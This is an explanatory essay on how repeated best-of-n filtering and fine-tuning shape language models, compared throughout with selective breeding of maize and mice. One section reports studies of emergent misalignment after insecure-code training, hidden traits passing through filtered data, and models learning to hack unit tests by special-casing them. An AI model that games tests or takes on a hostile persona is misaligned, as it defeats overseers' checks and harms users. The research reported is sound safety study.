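All of this concerns traits that appear in the responses, on prompts like those in the loop. The same weights also produce the model's behaviour everywhere else. A small update therefore changes other behaviours too, and the first-order effect is easy to write down. Let B be some behaviour outside the loop, such as the probability of a flattering reply to a user's poem. For each response y in the pool, let g(y) be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more likely. The product g(y)·∇B is then the influence of training on y on the behaviour B. With learning rate η and the weights w from the Price equation, one small step on the kept responses changes B by about

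ΔB ≈ η · Cov(w, g·∇B).

The formula assumes that the model wrote the responses itself, at a temperature of 1. In that case, g averages to zero over the pool, and training on unselected responses would change nothing on average. The formula has the same form as the forecast for a trait in the text, with influence in place of length or tone. But influence can't be measured from the text alone, because it depends on how the model's weights connect one behaviour to another, much as a correlated response in animals depends on genes that the breeder does not see. Two answers may score alike on every classifier and still push B in opposite directions.

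#### Emergent misalignment

In the best-known example of such spread, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models to write code with security holes, and the resulting models gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of such answers was 20% on eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Secure code did not have this effect. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the same insecure code mostly did not have it either when presented as material for a security course. The experiment used a fixed set of training examples, with no filtering by reward.

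Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only the two largest instruction-tuned ones, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned under both random seeds. The change came late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. A filtering loop trains on similar text every round, so it could pass that point unnoticed, although ten rounds on fresh samples may not act like ten passes through one fixed set.

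Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts the explanations into a misaligned persona that the model already contained, an inference from the data about the author's intentions, and properties of the training process, and calls the question open. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives striking support to the persona explanation. It identifies a small set of directions in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%. The set of directions resembles a pleiotropic gene in that it is one internal feature with effects in many areas.

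Some of the spread may be predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's activations on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, could predict how aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. Emergent misalignment is also far easier to undo than a genetic change. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples suppressed it completely.

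#### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a trait can pass through text that does not display it. They gave a "teacher" model a preference, for instance with an instruction that it loves cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than before, even though a format filter had removed every word about animals from the training data. The filter removed 23 to 38% of the number sequences, according to Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, and each student trained on 10,000 of those that remained.

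Vo and colleagues extended the chain to ten generations, using a preference for owls in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained on number sequences generated by its predecessor. The first teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, their students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers' output passed the format filter unusually often.

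In the number experiments, a trait transfers only if teacher and student start from the same model or behave very similarly. A filtering loop always meets this condition, but whether it can transfer hidden traits also depends on which model the team fine-tunes. If the team fine-tunes the current model, as in RAFT, teacher and student are identical at the start of the round, so there is no hidden difference to pass on. If the team goes back to the starting checkpoint each round, the text comes from a model that earlier rounds have already changed. Training on that text can pass any of those changes to the checkpoint, including changes that no classifier can detect in the text.

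The effect may be narrower than the first reports suggested. Vo and colleagues note that in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and vanished when the researchers updated all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found it reliably only under such restricted updates, but treats this as a clue to the mechanism rather than an artefact.

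*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a variant by Aden-Ali and colleagues that is closer to reward-ranked filtering. The researchers score existing preference data by how well it agrees with a teacher told to have some trait, then train on the selected data, none of which the teacher wrote. Vo and colleagues report that the trait transferred even between different model architectures. Selection alone can evidently transfer a trait if the score is sensitive to it, and a reward model with a hidden bias could provide such a score.

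*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) proposes measuring the spread with a trait-transfer matrix, which records how much each trait of a teacher model changes each trait of its student. The matrix is laid out like the tables of genetic correlations that breeders use.

#### A filter with perfect labels

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Ariana Azarbal and colleagues ran the experiment that most resembles a filtering round. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one listed test was wrong, so a program could pass all the tests only by treating that case specially. They counted this as a hack. When an added instruction urged the model to pass the tests at any cost, 28% of its solutions were hacks. The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks. This left 146 honest solutions, which they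 also checked by hand.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions without the instruction, and it hacked more often on new problems of the same kind. When they left the instruction in the training data, hacking fell. The increase probably came from the reasoning the model wrote before each solution. Half of the kept responses mentioned the tests, 32% stated an aim to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. The filter checked only the final program, so this focus on the tests stayed in the training data. Part of the effect was therefore visible in the text to anyone who measured that focus. Training on the programs without the reasoning would show how much of the effect was not visible, but the researchers did not do this.

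The result depends on how much the model hacked before training. The same 146 solutions also increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a great deal. In every model, though, hacking was more common after training without the instruction than after training with it. A loop reproduces this hazard if it samples under a special instruction and deletes it before training, but not if it uses the same prompt for both steps. Azarbal has since reversed the procedure in a method called recontextualization, which samples under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and trains under prompts that tolerate it.

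#### Training without selection

Some changes attributed to a filter may have other causes. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately gave open models various bad habits, then had the models write their own new training data. Several of their methods sampled k responses and kept the one with the highest score. They proved that this raises the rate of a bad habit if the habit is more common at higher scores, and lowers it if the habit is rarer there. In most of their models, the rate usually differed by less than ten percentage points between the lowest and highest scores, so selection should have had little effect.

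Fine-tuning nevertheless changed the models substantially. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to cheat on its tasks, training on the most confident of 16 responses reduced cheating by 9.8 points, while training on a single response with no selection reduced it by 17.1. Africa and Mani conclude that the overall shift in the training text mattered more than the choice among candidates, although selection did seem to matter for agreement with users' mistakes. The formula for ΔB gives no average change without selection, but it assumes many samples at temperature 1 and one small step. Africa and Mani trained on about 500 responses, and some of their methods altered the sampling or added text.

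A filtering loop therefore needs a control like the White Leghorns' unselected line. The control is a copy of the model trained for the same number of steps on randomly chosen responses from the same pools.

### Selective breeding as an analogy for gradient training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare AI training to natural selection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people invented contraception. They argue that training a system towards a goal similarly gives little assurance that the system will pursue it. A common reply is that selective breeding is a better comparison, because developers choose the training material and the score, as breeders choose the housing and the breeding stock. Developers can also stop, look at the result and change course. On this view, dogs are a mildly encouraging example, since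 most breeds are safe to live with and those that aren't were often bred to fight or guard.

The comparison with selective breeding fits reward-ranked filtering better than it fits most kinds of training. Both rank candidates and keep the best, and the Price equation describes both without adjustment. In a filtering loop, the reward reaches the model only through the decision to keep or discard a whole response, which is as crude as a breeder's decision about a whole animal. The usual objection to the comparison is that gradient descent is far more precise than breeding, since it adjusts every weight in response to every word, while a breeder has to wait for mutation and recombination to produce something useful. But in a filtering loop that precision goes into copying the kept responses, including any traits that come with them.

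A second objection is that a language model has a concept of what people want from it, and training can connect its behaviour to that concept. No dog has a gene for the concept of what its owner wants. This difference makes gradient training look more promising than breeding as a way to instil good conduct, but it also gives side effects a way to spread that genes do not provide. On the persona account of emergent misalignment, training on insecure code causes broader misbehaviour because the model has a general concept of a malicious author and uses it in many settings.

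The analogy with breeding is weakest on how long an estimate stays accurate. Breeders can use an estimate of a genetic correlation for several generations because the genes behind it change slowly. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the misalignment appeared within a single pass of about 40 steps, and 200 examples were enough to remove it in the earlier OpenAI model. An estimate of how one behaviour affects another may therefore be out of date after one round. People who prefer to compare AI training with human learning can cite this speed as support, although a person's sense of reward is largely fixed by biology, while a developer can quickly rewrite a reward model.

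Developers can save the model before a round, run the round once with the filter and once with random selection, and compare the two resulting models on any prompt. Breeders lack this advantage because they cannot raise the same generation twice.

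## How repeated rounds use up variation

The forecast of 2.8 points is for a single round of best-of-8. Three rounds would shift the trait by about 6.1 points, not 8.5, because each round leaves less variation in reward for the next one to select on. Animal breeders see the same slowdown, but it stops after a few generations because reproduction restores part of the variation.

### Three rounds of best-of-8 equal one round of best-of-512

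Suppose fine-tuning copies the kept responses exactly, so that the new model gives each response as often as the filter kept it. Let F(r) be the probability that a response from the starting model has a reward of at most r. The best of n responses has a reward of at most r only if all n do, and the probability of that is F(r)ⁿ. After one round, this is the new model's own distribution. The best of n responses from the new model therefore has the distribution

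(F(r)ⁿ)ⁿ = F(r)^(n²),

and after M rounds the exponent is n^M. That is the distribution for the best of n^M responses from the starting model. If no two responses have the same reward, the reward identifies the response, so the two procedures agree on every other trait as well. A fixed rule for breaking ties has the same effect.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) states this identity and bases a training method on it, repeating a small best-of-n many times instead of using a large n once. It also gives the factor by which best-of-n multiplies a response's probability. When a model rarely gives the same response twice, the factor is n · pⁿ⁻¹, where p is the share of responses with a lower reward. For a response with a higher reward than 90% of the others, one round of best-of-8 gives a factor of 3.8. After two rounds, the combined factor is 64 × 0.9⁶³, or 0.08. Repeated filtering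 thus eliminates good responses too, a round or so later than the bad ones.

The table continues the earlier example, with ρ = 0.2, σ_Y = 10 points, normally distributed rewards and exact copying.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Equivalent single round | Total shift in the trait | Reward variance left | ρ for the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 100% | 0.20 |
| 1 | best-of-8 | 2.8 points | 37% | 0.12 |
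| 2 | best-of-64 | 4.7 points | 20% | 0.09 |
| 3 | best-of-512 | 6.1 points | 14% | 0.08 |

The trait keeps about 97% of its variance throughout. Reward accounts for only ρ², or 4%, of that variance, so losing all variation in reward would remove at most 4%. After the first round, the variance that reward accounts for falls to 37% of its original value, and the rest is unchanged. The correlation between the trait and reward therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × √(0.373/0.975), or 0.12.

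ρ falls after the first round because the remaining responses differ less in reward. A team that measures it again before the second round may mistake the fall for an improvement in the reward model, but the model has not changed, and each extra point of reward still goes with as many extra points of the trait as before. With the new ρ and σ_Y, the one-round formula predicts a further 1.7 points. The true figure is 1.8, because the rewards of the first round's winners are slightly skewed, which raises i from 1.42 to about 1.51.

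### How far the model has moved

Developers often summarise the total change in a model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the new model makes each response than the old one did. Many papers give it for best-of-n as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 1.2 after one round of best-of-8, 3.2 after two and 5.2 after three.

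Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability and the reward model prefers the second. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. For three rounds of best-of-8, n is effectively 512, so every response would need a probability well below one in 262,000. Long essays probably meet this condition, but short factual answers do not.

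A small divergence is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept its variety. In the two-answer example, the final model gives the same answer every time, yet its divergence is only 0.69. More generally, if the best response had probability ε at the start, a model that always gives that response has a divergence of log(1/ε).

### Where filtering ends if it runs forever

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a softer filter. It samples K responses and keeps one at random, with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the reward. They assume that rewards have a ceiling r*, that the starting model can come arbitrarily close to it, and that each new model fits the kept distribution perfectly. Their Lemma 2.2 then gives a minimum gain per round:

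E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_t[e^r] / e^(r*).

The guaranteed gain is larger when the responses vary more in reward. Since the average can't exceed its upper limit, the variance has to shrink towards zero, and the average approaches e^(r*).

Their Theorem 2.1 shows that the loop converges to the starting distribution restricted to top-reward responses, provided that the starting model gives such responses with positive probability. All lower-reward responses disappear, and the top-reward responses keep their original odds relative to one another.

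This result depends on the ceiling. With a very large K, each round multiplies a response's probability by e^r and rescales. If rewards followed a bell curve with no upper limit, this would shift the curve upwards without narrowing it. Best-of-n is harsher and narrows even that curve, as the table shows.

The theorem implies that a trait unrelated to reward keeps its initial average. If 10% of responses use British spelling at every level of reward, 10% of the top responses do too, so the share stays at 10% however long the loop runs. The share has to be the same at every reward level because, even with zero correlation overall, the top responses can have a different share from the rest. A trait that varies with reward ends at the average it had among the top responses at the start.

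The guarantee is weaker when few responses share the top reward. A reward model with finely graded scores may score one response to each prompt above all others. If the model always gives that response, the responses within a pool don't vary in any trait, whether or not the trait is related to reward. About 10% of prompts would still get British spelling, but they would be the same prompts every time. The 97% in the worked example therefore holds only while n^M is small compared with the number of distinct responses the model can give.

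If a filter keeps every correct answer and the model copies the distribution of kept answers exactly, every response passes after one round and the filter has nothing left to remove. Any variety among correct answers lost in later rounds must have another cause.

The limit also depends on using a single fixed reward. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) proved in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that filtering with several reward functions can converge, under certain conditions, to a stable distribution spread over the responses that the different functions favour.

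### Why a flock keeps most of its variation

In animal breeding, the corresponding loss is called the Bulmer effect. Parents chosen by truncation selection resemble one another more than members of the whole flock do. They also tend to carry favourable alleles of some genes together with unfavourable alleles of others, since an animal strong in one respect can clear the cut-off while weak in another. The effects of these alleles partly cancel out, so breeding values vary less even if no allele has become rarer.

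Van Grevenhof, Van Arendonk and Bijma (2012), in *Response to genomic selection*, give the size of the effect. Among the selected parents, the variance of the score falls by a proportion

k = i(i − x),

where x is the cut-off in standard deviations above the mean. For selection on an animal's own trait, the next generation's genetic variance is

V' = ½V(1 − kh²) + ½V₀,

where V is the current genetic variance and V₀ the variance before selection began. The first term is the variation between families. It is half the variance among the selected parents, because averaging two parents halves the variance. Heritability appears because the score reveals breeding values only in part. The second term is the variation within families. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so full sisters differ, and selection of their parents hardly reduces those differences when many genes each have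 a small effect.

Suppose V₀ is 1, the environmental variance is also 1, and the breeder keeps the top eighth. Then x is 1.15, i is 1.65 and k is 0.82. Heritability starts at 0.5, so the genetic variance falls to 0.80 after one generation and 0.75 after two, and settles at 1/√(1 + k), or 0.74. Progress per generation levels off about a fifth below its starting rate. If the breeder then stopped selecting, the variance would recover half of its remaining loss each generation.

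Exact copying of responses adds no second term and doesn't average two parents, so V' = V(1 − k). For best-of-8, k is 0.63, so the first round reduces the variance to 37% of its starting value. The variance keeps falling in later rounds, but by less than this formula predicts, because the winners' rewards no longer follow a bell curve.

Battagin, Gorjanc and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of manipulating recombination rates on response to selection*, varied the recombination rate in simulated livestock. After 40 generations with 2.4% of males selected, 46% of the genetic variance remained at the highest rate, which was 20 times the normal rate, and 1% remained at the lowest. Even the highest rate did not preserve all the variance, because recombination can't recover an allele the population has lost.

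Fine-tuning one model on all the kept responses may similarly restore some reward variance. The model can combine the opening of one kept answer with the structure of another and produce a response that was in neither pool. How much variance this restores would have to be measured in each loop by comparing the spread of rewards in the new pools with the spread among the kept responses.

### What sampling and fitting add or remove

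At a sampling temperature of 1, words are sampled at the probabilities the model assigns them. If the model gives one word a probability of 99% and an alternative 1%, the alternative appears in 4.5% of samples at a temperature of 1.5 and in 0.14% at 0.7. A temperature above 1 restores variety, but much of it comes from poor word choices that lower the average reward. A temperature below 1 narrows the model in every round, regardless of how the reward model scores the samples. If the model learns to reproduce its samples exactly, sampling at 0.7 reduces the alternative's share to about one in 700 after the first round and one in 12,000 after the second.

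Common settings have a similar effect even at a temperature of 1. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on its own unfiltered answers. They sampled with top-p, which discards the least likely words at each step, and trained on each answer twice. Over four rounds, the entropy of the answers (a measure of how unpredictable each next word is) fell by 60%.

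Training once on each answer removed most of the decline, and turning off top-p removed a smaller part. With both changes, entropy was 0.292 at the start and 0.296 after four rounds, in a single run. This agrees with the earlier calculation that training on unselected samples changes nothing on average. In the standard version, top-p left only one possible word at 73% of steps in the first round and at 90% after five rounds, so the narrowing reinforced itself. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, so tracking it would not have revealed the narrowing.

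Imperfect fitting can also add variety. Fine-tuning on kept responses penalises a model heavily for giving any of them a low probability, and less for giving probability to other responses. Sessa and colleagues note that a model that can't match the kept set exactly may therefore spread probability too widely. In their summarisation experiment, a model trained with this objective reached lower rewards than models trained with alternatives that concentrate on the most probable responses.

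These additions fit into one line. If sampling and fitting add a fixed variance N to reward in every round, and selection removes a proportion k, then

V' = (1 − k)V + N,

and the variance settles at N/k. With k = 0.63 and an N equal to 20% of the original variance, it settles at about 32%.

### A model in which variance never collapses

Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, arrived at an equation of this form from quantitative genetics. They repeatedly fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on its own pictures. They treated the guidance setting, which controls how closely each picture follows its prompt, as truncation selection on fine detail, and used no reward model to rank the pictures. In their Theorem 4.1, the trait's variance converges to a fixed positive value, and its mean moves by the same amount every round.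 If selection keeps the top eighth, the variance settles at 1.22 times the environmental variance, and the mean moves by 0.33 environmental standard deviations a round.

This contradicts the vanishing variance of Ferbach and colleagues only because the two models make different assumptions about noise. Yoon and colleagues add the full environmental variance again in every round, much as new weather affects a flock each year. Without this noise, the variance in their equation falls to zero and the mean stops changing. They set the noise's standard deviation to 0.25 without measuring it. That is more than four times the standard deviation of 0.056 that they measured for the trait in the original pictures.

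The model also treats inheritance differently for the mean and the variance. The next generation's mean inherits only the genetic part of the selected group's advantage, while its genetic variance equals the group's whole observed variance. A generator that copies its training pictures should pass on both the advantage and the variance in full, and the mean would then move more than five times as fast.

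The model reproduced the trend in fine detail over six rounds, with different truncation points for each guidance setting. But the measured variety of the pictures fell in all the experiments, so a trait can keep a stable variance while the output as a whole becomes less varied. For a language model, if the spread of rewards within pools falls along the lines of 37%, 20% and 14%, fine-tuning is close to exact copying. If the spread levels off early, sampling and fitting are adding variation back.

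### Chance losses from small kept sets

Selection is not the only process that removes variation. A kept set is a finite sample, so the frequency of a trait in it differs by chance from the frequency in the pools, and the next model learns the chance value. Geneticists call this drift. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, showed that when a simple word-frequency model learns repeatedly from its own text, it follows the standard genetic model of drift exactly. If a word has frequency μ and each round trains on M freshly sampled words, the next frequency has

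mean μ and variance μ(1 − μ)/M,

and the word disappears from the sample with probability (1 − μ)^M. Rare forms therefore disappear first, although nothing selects against them.

The same formula applies to a habit that is either present or absent in a response, with M as the number of kept responses. A habit found in one response in a thousand has a 13% chance of being absent from a kept set of 2,048 responses and an 86% chance with a set of 146. The habit disappears permanently only if the model then gives it a probability of exactly zero, which a neural network practically never does.

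Drift is random in direction, so runs with different random seeds scatter around the shift that selection causes. In the worked example, selection shifts the trait's mean by 2.8 points a round, and with 2,000 kept responses the chance error in that mean is about 0.2 points. With 100 kept responses, the error is 1 point.

Large livestock populations also lose more genetic variance to selection than to drift. Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020), in *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*, separated the two causes in 1.8 million milk records from French dairy sheep, covering about ten generations. Selection had removed roughly 10% of the variance and drift roughly 3%. The loss from selection shrank after the breeders changed their goals.

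Unlike a flock of this size, a filtering loop has a sample size of 1 for any one prompt, because best-of-n keeps a single response to each. If the loop reuses its prompts and trains several times on each answer, the model may learn that answer instead of the distribution it came from. Drawing new prompts each round, as RAFT did from its set of 82,000, reduces this risk.

A software setting can also reduce variation. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gives every prompt in a batch the same random draws if the developer sets one seed for the batch. If that seed is reused in every generation, chance favors the same words each time, and training makes them still more likely. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. With a separate seed for each request, it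 stayed at 0.999. From the text alone, the drop in the first run could have been mistaken for an effect of the filter.

### Measured losses in language models

*RAFT* reported falling variety only as a symptom of the emoji problem. More recent measurements show that variety can fall without such a fault in the score. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares RAFT++, an updated version that trains only on successful answers, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also trains the model away from failures. Entropy fell much faster under RAFT++. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but GRPO overtook it once the entropy of the RAFT++ model was low.

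*ProofOptimizer* (2025) found the opposite ranking in models that shorten mathematical proofs. Expert iteration, another name for sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, gave better results with 32 attempts at each proof, while reinforcement learning did better with one. The advantage at 32 attempts suggests that the filtered model's attempts varied more. Entropy measures variety in the choice of each word, whereas the best of 32 attempts depends on whether whole solutions differ, so neither result settles which method preserves more variety in general.

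Average scores can hide the loss of variation under other training methods too. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes models trained to imitate how they themselves behave when shown a correct sampled answer. Their average accuracy was strong, but giving them more attempts often solved hardly any more problems, probably because the extra attempts were near-copies of the first.

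*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) tracked the number of distinct outputs per 100 over four rounds of a preference-training method that rewards successful outputs. In one version, the count rose from 64 to 82 in the second round, then fell to 39 and finally 5, while accuracy rose from 34.3% to 36.5%. A check after the second round would have given no warning of the decline. The other three versions also ended with fewer distinct outputs than they started with, at 7, 33 and 63.

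The choice of measure can change the conclusion too. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) followed models trained for nine generations on their own text, sampled with the least likely words excluded. In five settings, the number of distinct words in a sample of fixed size fell to between a sixth and a twelfth of its starting value. The vocabulary of an instruction-tuned model sampled with a repetition penalty also shrank, but the model used the remaining words more evenly, so measuring evenness alone would have shown an improvement.

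*No Model Required* (Mitchell, 2026) includes a random-selection control, which most of these comparisons lack. In each of six generations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 80 long texts and trained on 40 of them, chosen either at random or by a filter. Mitchell measured variety by how rarely a text repeats its own earlier phrases, in bits per word. The more varied half of the first 80 texts averaged 3.98 bits per word. After six generations of random selection, the average was 0.79, so most of the variety disappeared without filtering, as one might expect from three passes through only 40 texts.

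Selecting the texts with the highest score on this measure slowed the decline, to 1.43, and left 30% more distinct words than random choice did. Selecting the texts that were least predictable to the model had no significant effect on vocabulary or repetition, because the texts hardly differed in predictability after one round of training. A third filter kept the texts with the fewest repeated four-word phrases, but the final model's output was as repetitive as that of the model trained on random texts.

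## Why selection plateaus and what can still change afterwards

Dong and colleagues ended each RAFT run when its average reward levelled off. Reward levels off when a loop runs out of variation, but it can also level off while plenty of variation remains. Breeders have seen both cases, and in one mouse experiment the genes seem to have kept changing for about ten years after the selected trait stopped changing.

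### Robertson's limit

In 1960 Alan Robertson worked out how far selection can go in a population of limited size. Chance removes genetic variation in every generation, because parents pass on only half of their alleles and some animals leave no offspring. The effective population size, N_e, is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose variation at the same rate. N_e is usually smaller than the actual number of animals, since some breed more than others.

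Lecture notes from ICTS (2024), a research centre in Bengaluru, derive the limit in a few lines. Chance multiplies the genetic variance by 1 − 1/(2N_e) each generation. If the response is proportional to that variance and the strength of selection stays the same, the total response is the first generation's response, R₁, times a geometric series:

R_total = R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/2N_e) + (1 − 1/2N_e)² + …] = 2N_e R₁.

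The response reaches half of its total after about 1.4N_e generations, when (1 − 1/2N_e)ᵗ falls to one half. With an N_e of 50, a breeder could gain at most 100 times the first generation's response, and would have half of that after about 70 generations.

The derivation assumes that the trait depends on very many genes whose small effects add up, so selection itself hardly changes how common any allele is. If fewer genes with larger effects are involved, selection soon fixes the favourable alleles, so that every animal carries them, and progress ends earlier. But the total can be well above 2N_e when some alleles mask others, as Roberts (1966) notes in *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse I*.

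A breeder who keeps fewer parents gains more per generation but lowers the effective population size (N_e), which lowers the limit on total response. According to Robertson's theory, keeping half of the animals gives the largest total response. Splitting a population also lowers the limit. In *Strategies to Assure Optimal Trade-Offs Among Competing Objectives*, a study of soybean breeding, one central population levelled off at an average of 58% of the best result its founders' genes allowed, while isolated families levelled off at 16.5%.

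Real populations often stop responding to selection well before chance would stop them. Roberts examined mouse lines in Edinburgh that had been selected on body weight until the lines no longer responded. In the five lines suited to the analysis, the effective population size (N_e) was between 14 and 19, so half of the response should have taken 20 to 26 generations, but it took only 4 to 10. Roberts concluded that selection had fixed nearly all the useful alleles before chance could eliminate them.

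The obvious counterpart of N_e in a filtering loop is the number of kept responses, M. For a habit that can appear in the answer to any prompt, chance removes about 1/M of the variance per round, or 1/2,048 in RAFT. For the answers to a single prompt, M is 1. A team can measure the loss directly by training a control model on randomly chosen responses and recording how much the reward variance within pools falls each round.

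Suppose the control loses 5% of its reward variance per round, so that the standard deviation of reward falls by about 2.5%. With full transmission, a filter's gain is proportional to that standard deviation, so the gains can add up to at most 40 times the first. Few loops will get near that figure, because selection removes far more variation than chance does. In best-of-8, the first round removes 63% of the reward variance if fine-tuning copies exactly. Robertson's limit is therefore a poor predictor of when a filtering loop will stop improving.

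### A century of selection on maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins began selecting maize at the University of Illinois for the protein and oil content of its kernels. According to *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds*, the protein lines came from a single variety, Burr's White. Hopkins started one line from the ears with the most protein and another from those with the least.

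Protein in the maize started at 10.9%. *The Effects of Selection* (1915), an early notice of the results, reported 14.83% in the high-protein line and 7.71% in the low-protein line. After 100 generations the figures were 32% and 4%, according to *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. Oil started at 4 to 6% and reached 20% in the high-oil line and 1% in the low-oil line.

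The high lines were still responding to selection after 100 generations. Hill describes a cross made at generation 70 between the high-oil and low-oil lines, which helps explain why. About 50 regions of the genome contributed to a difference of 17 percentage points in oil, none by more than about 0.3 points, so progress did not depend on any one region. Most of the response came from variation in the founding plants, but some must have come from new mutations. In many species, mutation adds about 0.1 percentage points to a trait's heritability each generation.

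The low-oil and low-protein lines did stop responding to selection. Oil cannot fall below zero, and Hill presumes that the low-protein line reached the minimum protein a seed needs to be viable. Labroo, Studer and Rutkoski (2021), in *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, say that progress in the low-oil line ended because there was too little oil left for the researchers to measure differences between ears.

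After 47 generations of selecting maize for high or low protein, the researchers started a new line from each and selected it in the opposite direction. According to *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value*, protein fell to 7% in the line taken from the high-protein maize, below the level at which the experiment began, and rose to 15% in the line taken from the low-protein maize. The earlier selection had therefore not used up the variation in either.

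### Mice that stopped running farther

*Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* (Hillis, Yadgary and colleagues, 2024) describes the High Runner experiment, which began in 1993 with 224 mice. After two generations of random mating, the researchers set up eight closed lines of ten breeding pairs each. Four lines are unselected controls. In the other four, each young mouse has a running wheel for six days, and the researchers breed from the male and the female in each family that run farthest on the last two days. This resembles best-of-n because each family has its own cut-off. After about 22 generations, three of the four selected lines had levelled off at 2.5 to 3 times the controls' distance, and the fourth did so a few generations later.

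*Limits to Behavioral Evolution* (Careau, Wolak and colleagues, 2013) examined records of almost 18,000 mice over 31 generations to find the cause of the plateau. The heritability of running in the selected lines was 0.13 in the first ten generations and 0.14 after the plateau began, so genetic variation had not run out. The selection differentials had shrunk but were still well above zero. The breeder's equation therefore predicted further progress, but none occurred. The response divided by the selection differential averaged 0.20 before the plateau and 0.04 afterwards, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

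Chance losses do not explain the plateau either. By generation 31 the average inbreeding coefficient, F, was 0.379. Solving F = 1 − (1 − 1/2N_e)ᵗ gives an N_e of about 33, so Robertson's halfway point would have come at about generation 46.

*An integrative genomic analysis of the Longshanks selection experiment for longer limbs* suggests that natural selection may have counteracted the breeders' selection. Careau and colleagues found evidence against this. Litters did not become smaller, and the mice that ran farthest left about as many offspring as the other chosen parents. The plateau could still be due to a physical limit on running or to alleles whose effects do not simply add up. Careau and colleagues note that determining the cause would have required further experiments when the lines plateaued.

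Hillis and colleagues compared the DNA of the selected and control lines at generation 22 and again at generation 61. They found 258 regions that differed at generation 22 but only 11 at generation 61, and the strongest differences at the two generations hardly overlapped. They call this "genetic churn" and illustrate it with joint pain. Suppose ten alleles can each make a mouse run farther, but any five are enough to reach the distance at which its joints hurt too much to continue. The population can then lose some of the ten and gain others without any change in how far the mice run.

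This explanation is incomplete. When the researchers simulated a ceiling on running, 31.5% of the locations that differed at generation 22 still differed at generation 61, or 22.7% after they allowed for sampling error. In the real mice, 9% still differed. The researchers suspect that interactions between genes explain some of the gap.

### Telling the causes apart

Reversing selection is the classic test for lost variation. In *The limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse II* (1966), Roberts applied it to a line of large mice and a line of small ones. The large line did not respond to selection for smaller size, so it had effectively no usable variation left. The small line responded readily to selection for larger size, so something other than a lack of variation had stopped it from getting smaller. Its gains tailed off well short of the original weight.

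Roberts also stopped selecting. The small line then moved slightly back towards its original weight, which suggests that natural selection had been opposing the breeder's selection, most likely because the smallest mice tended to die before they were old enough to be weighed.

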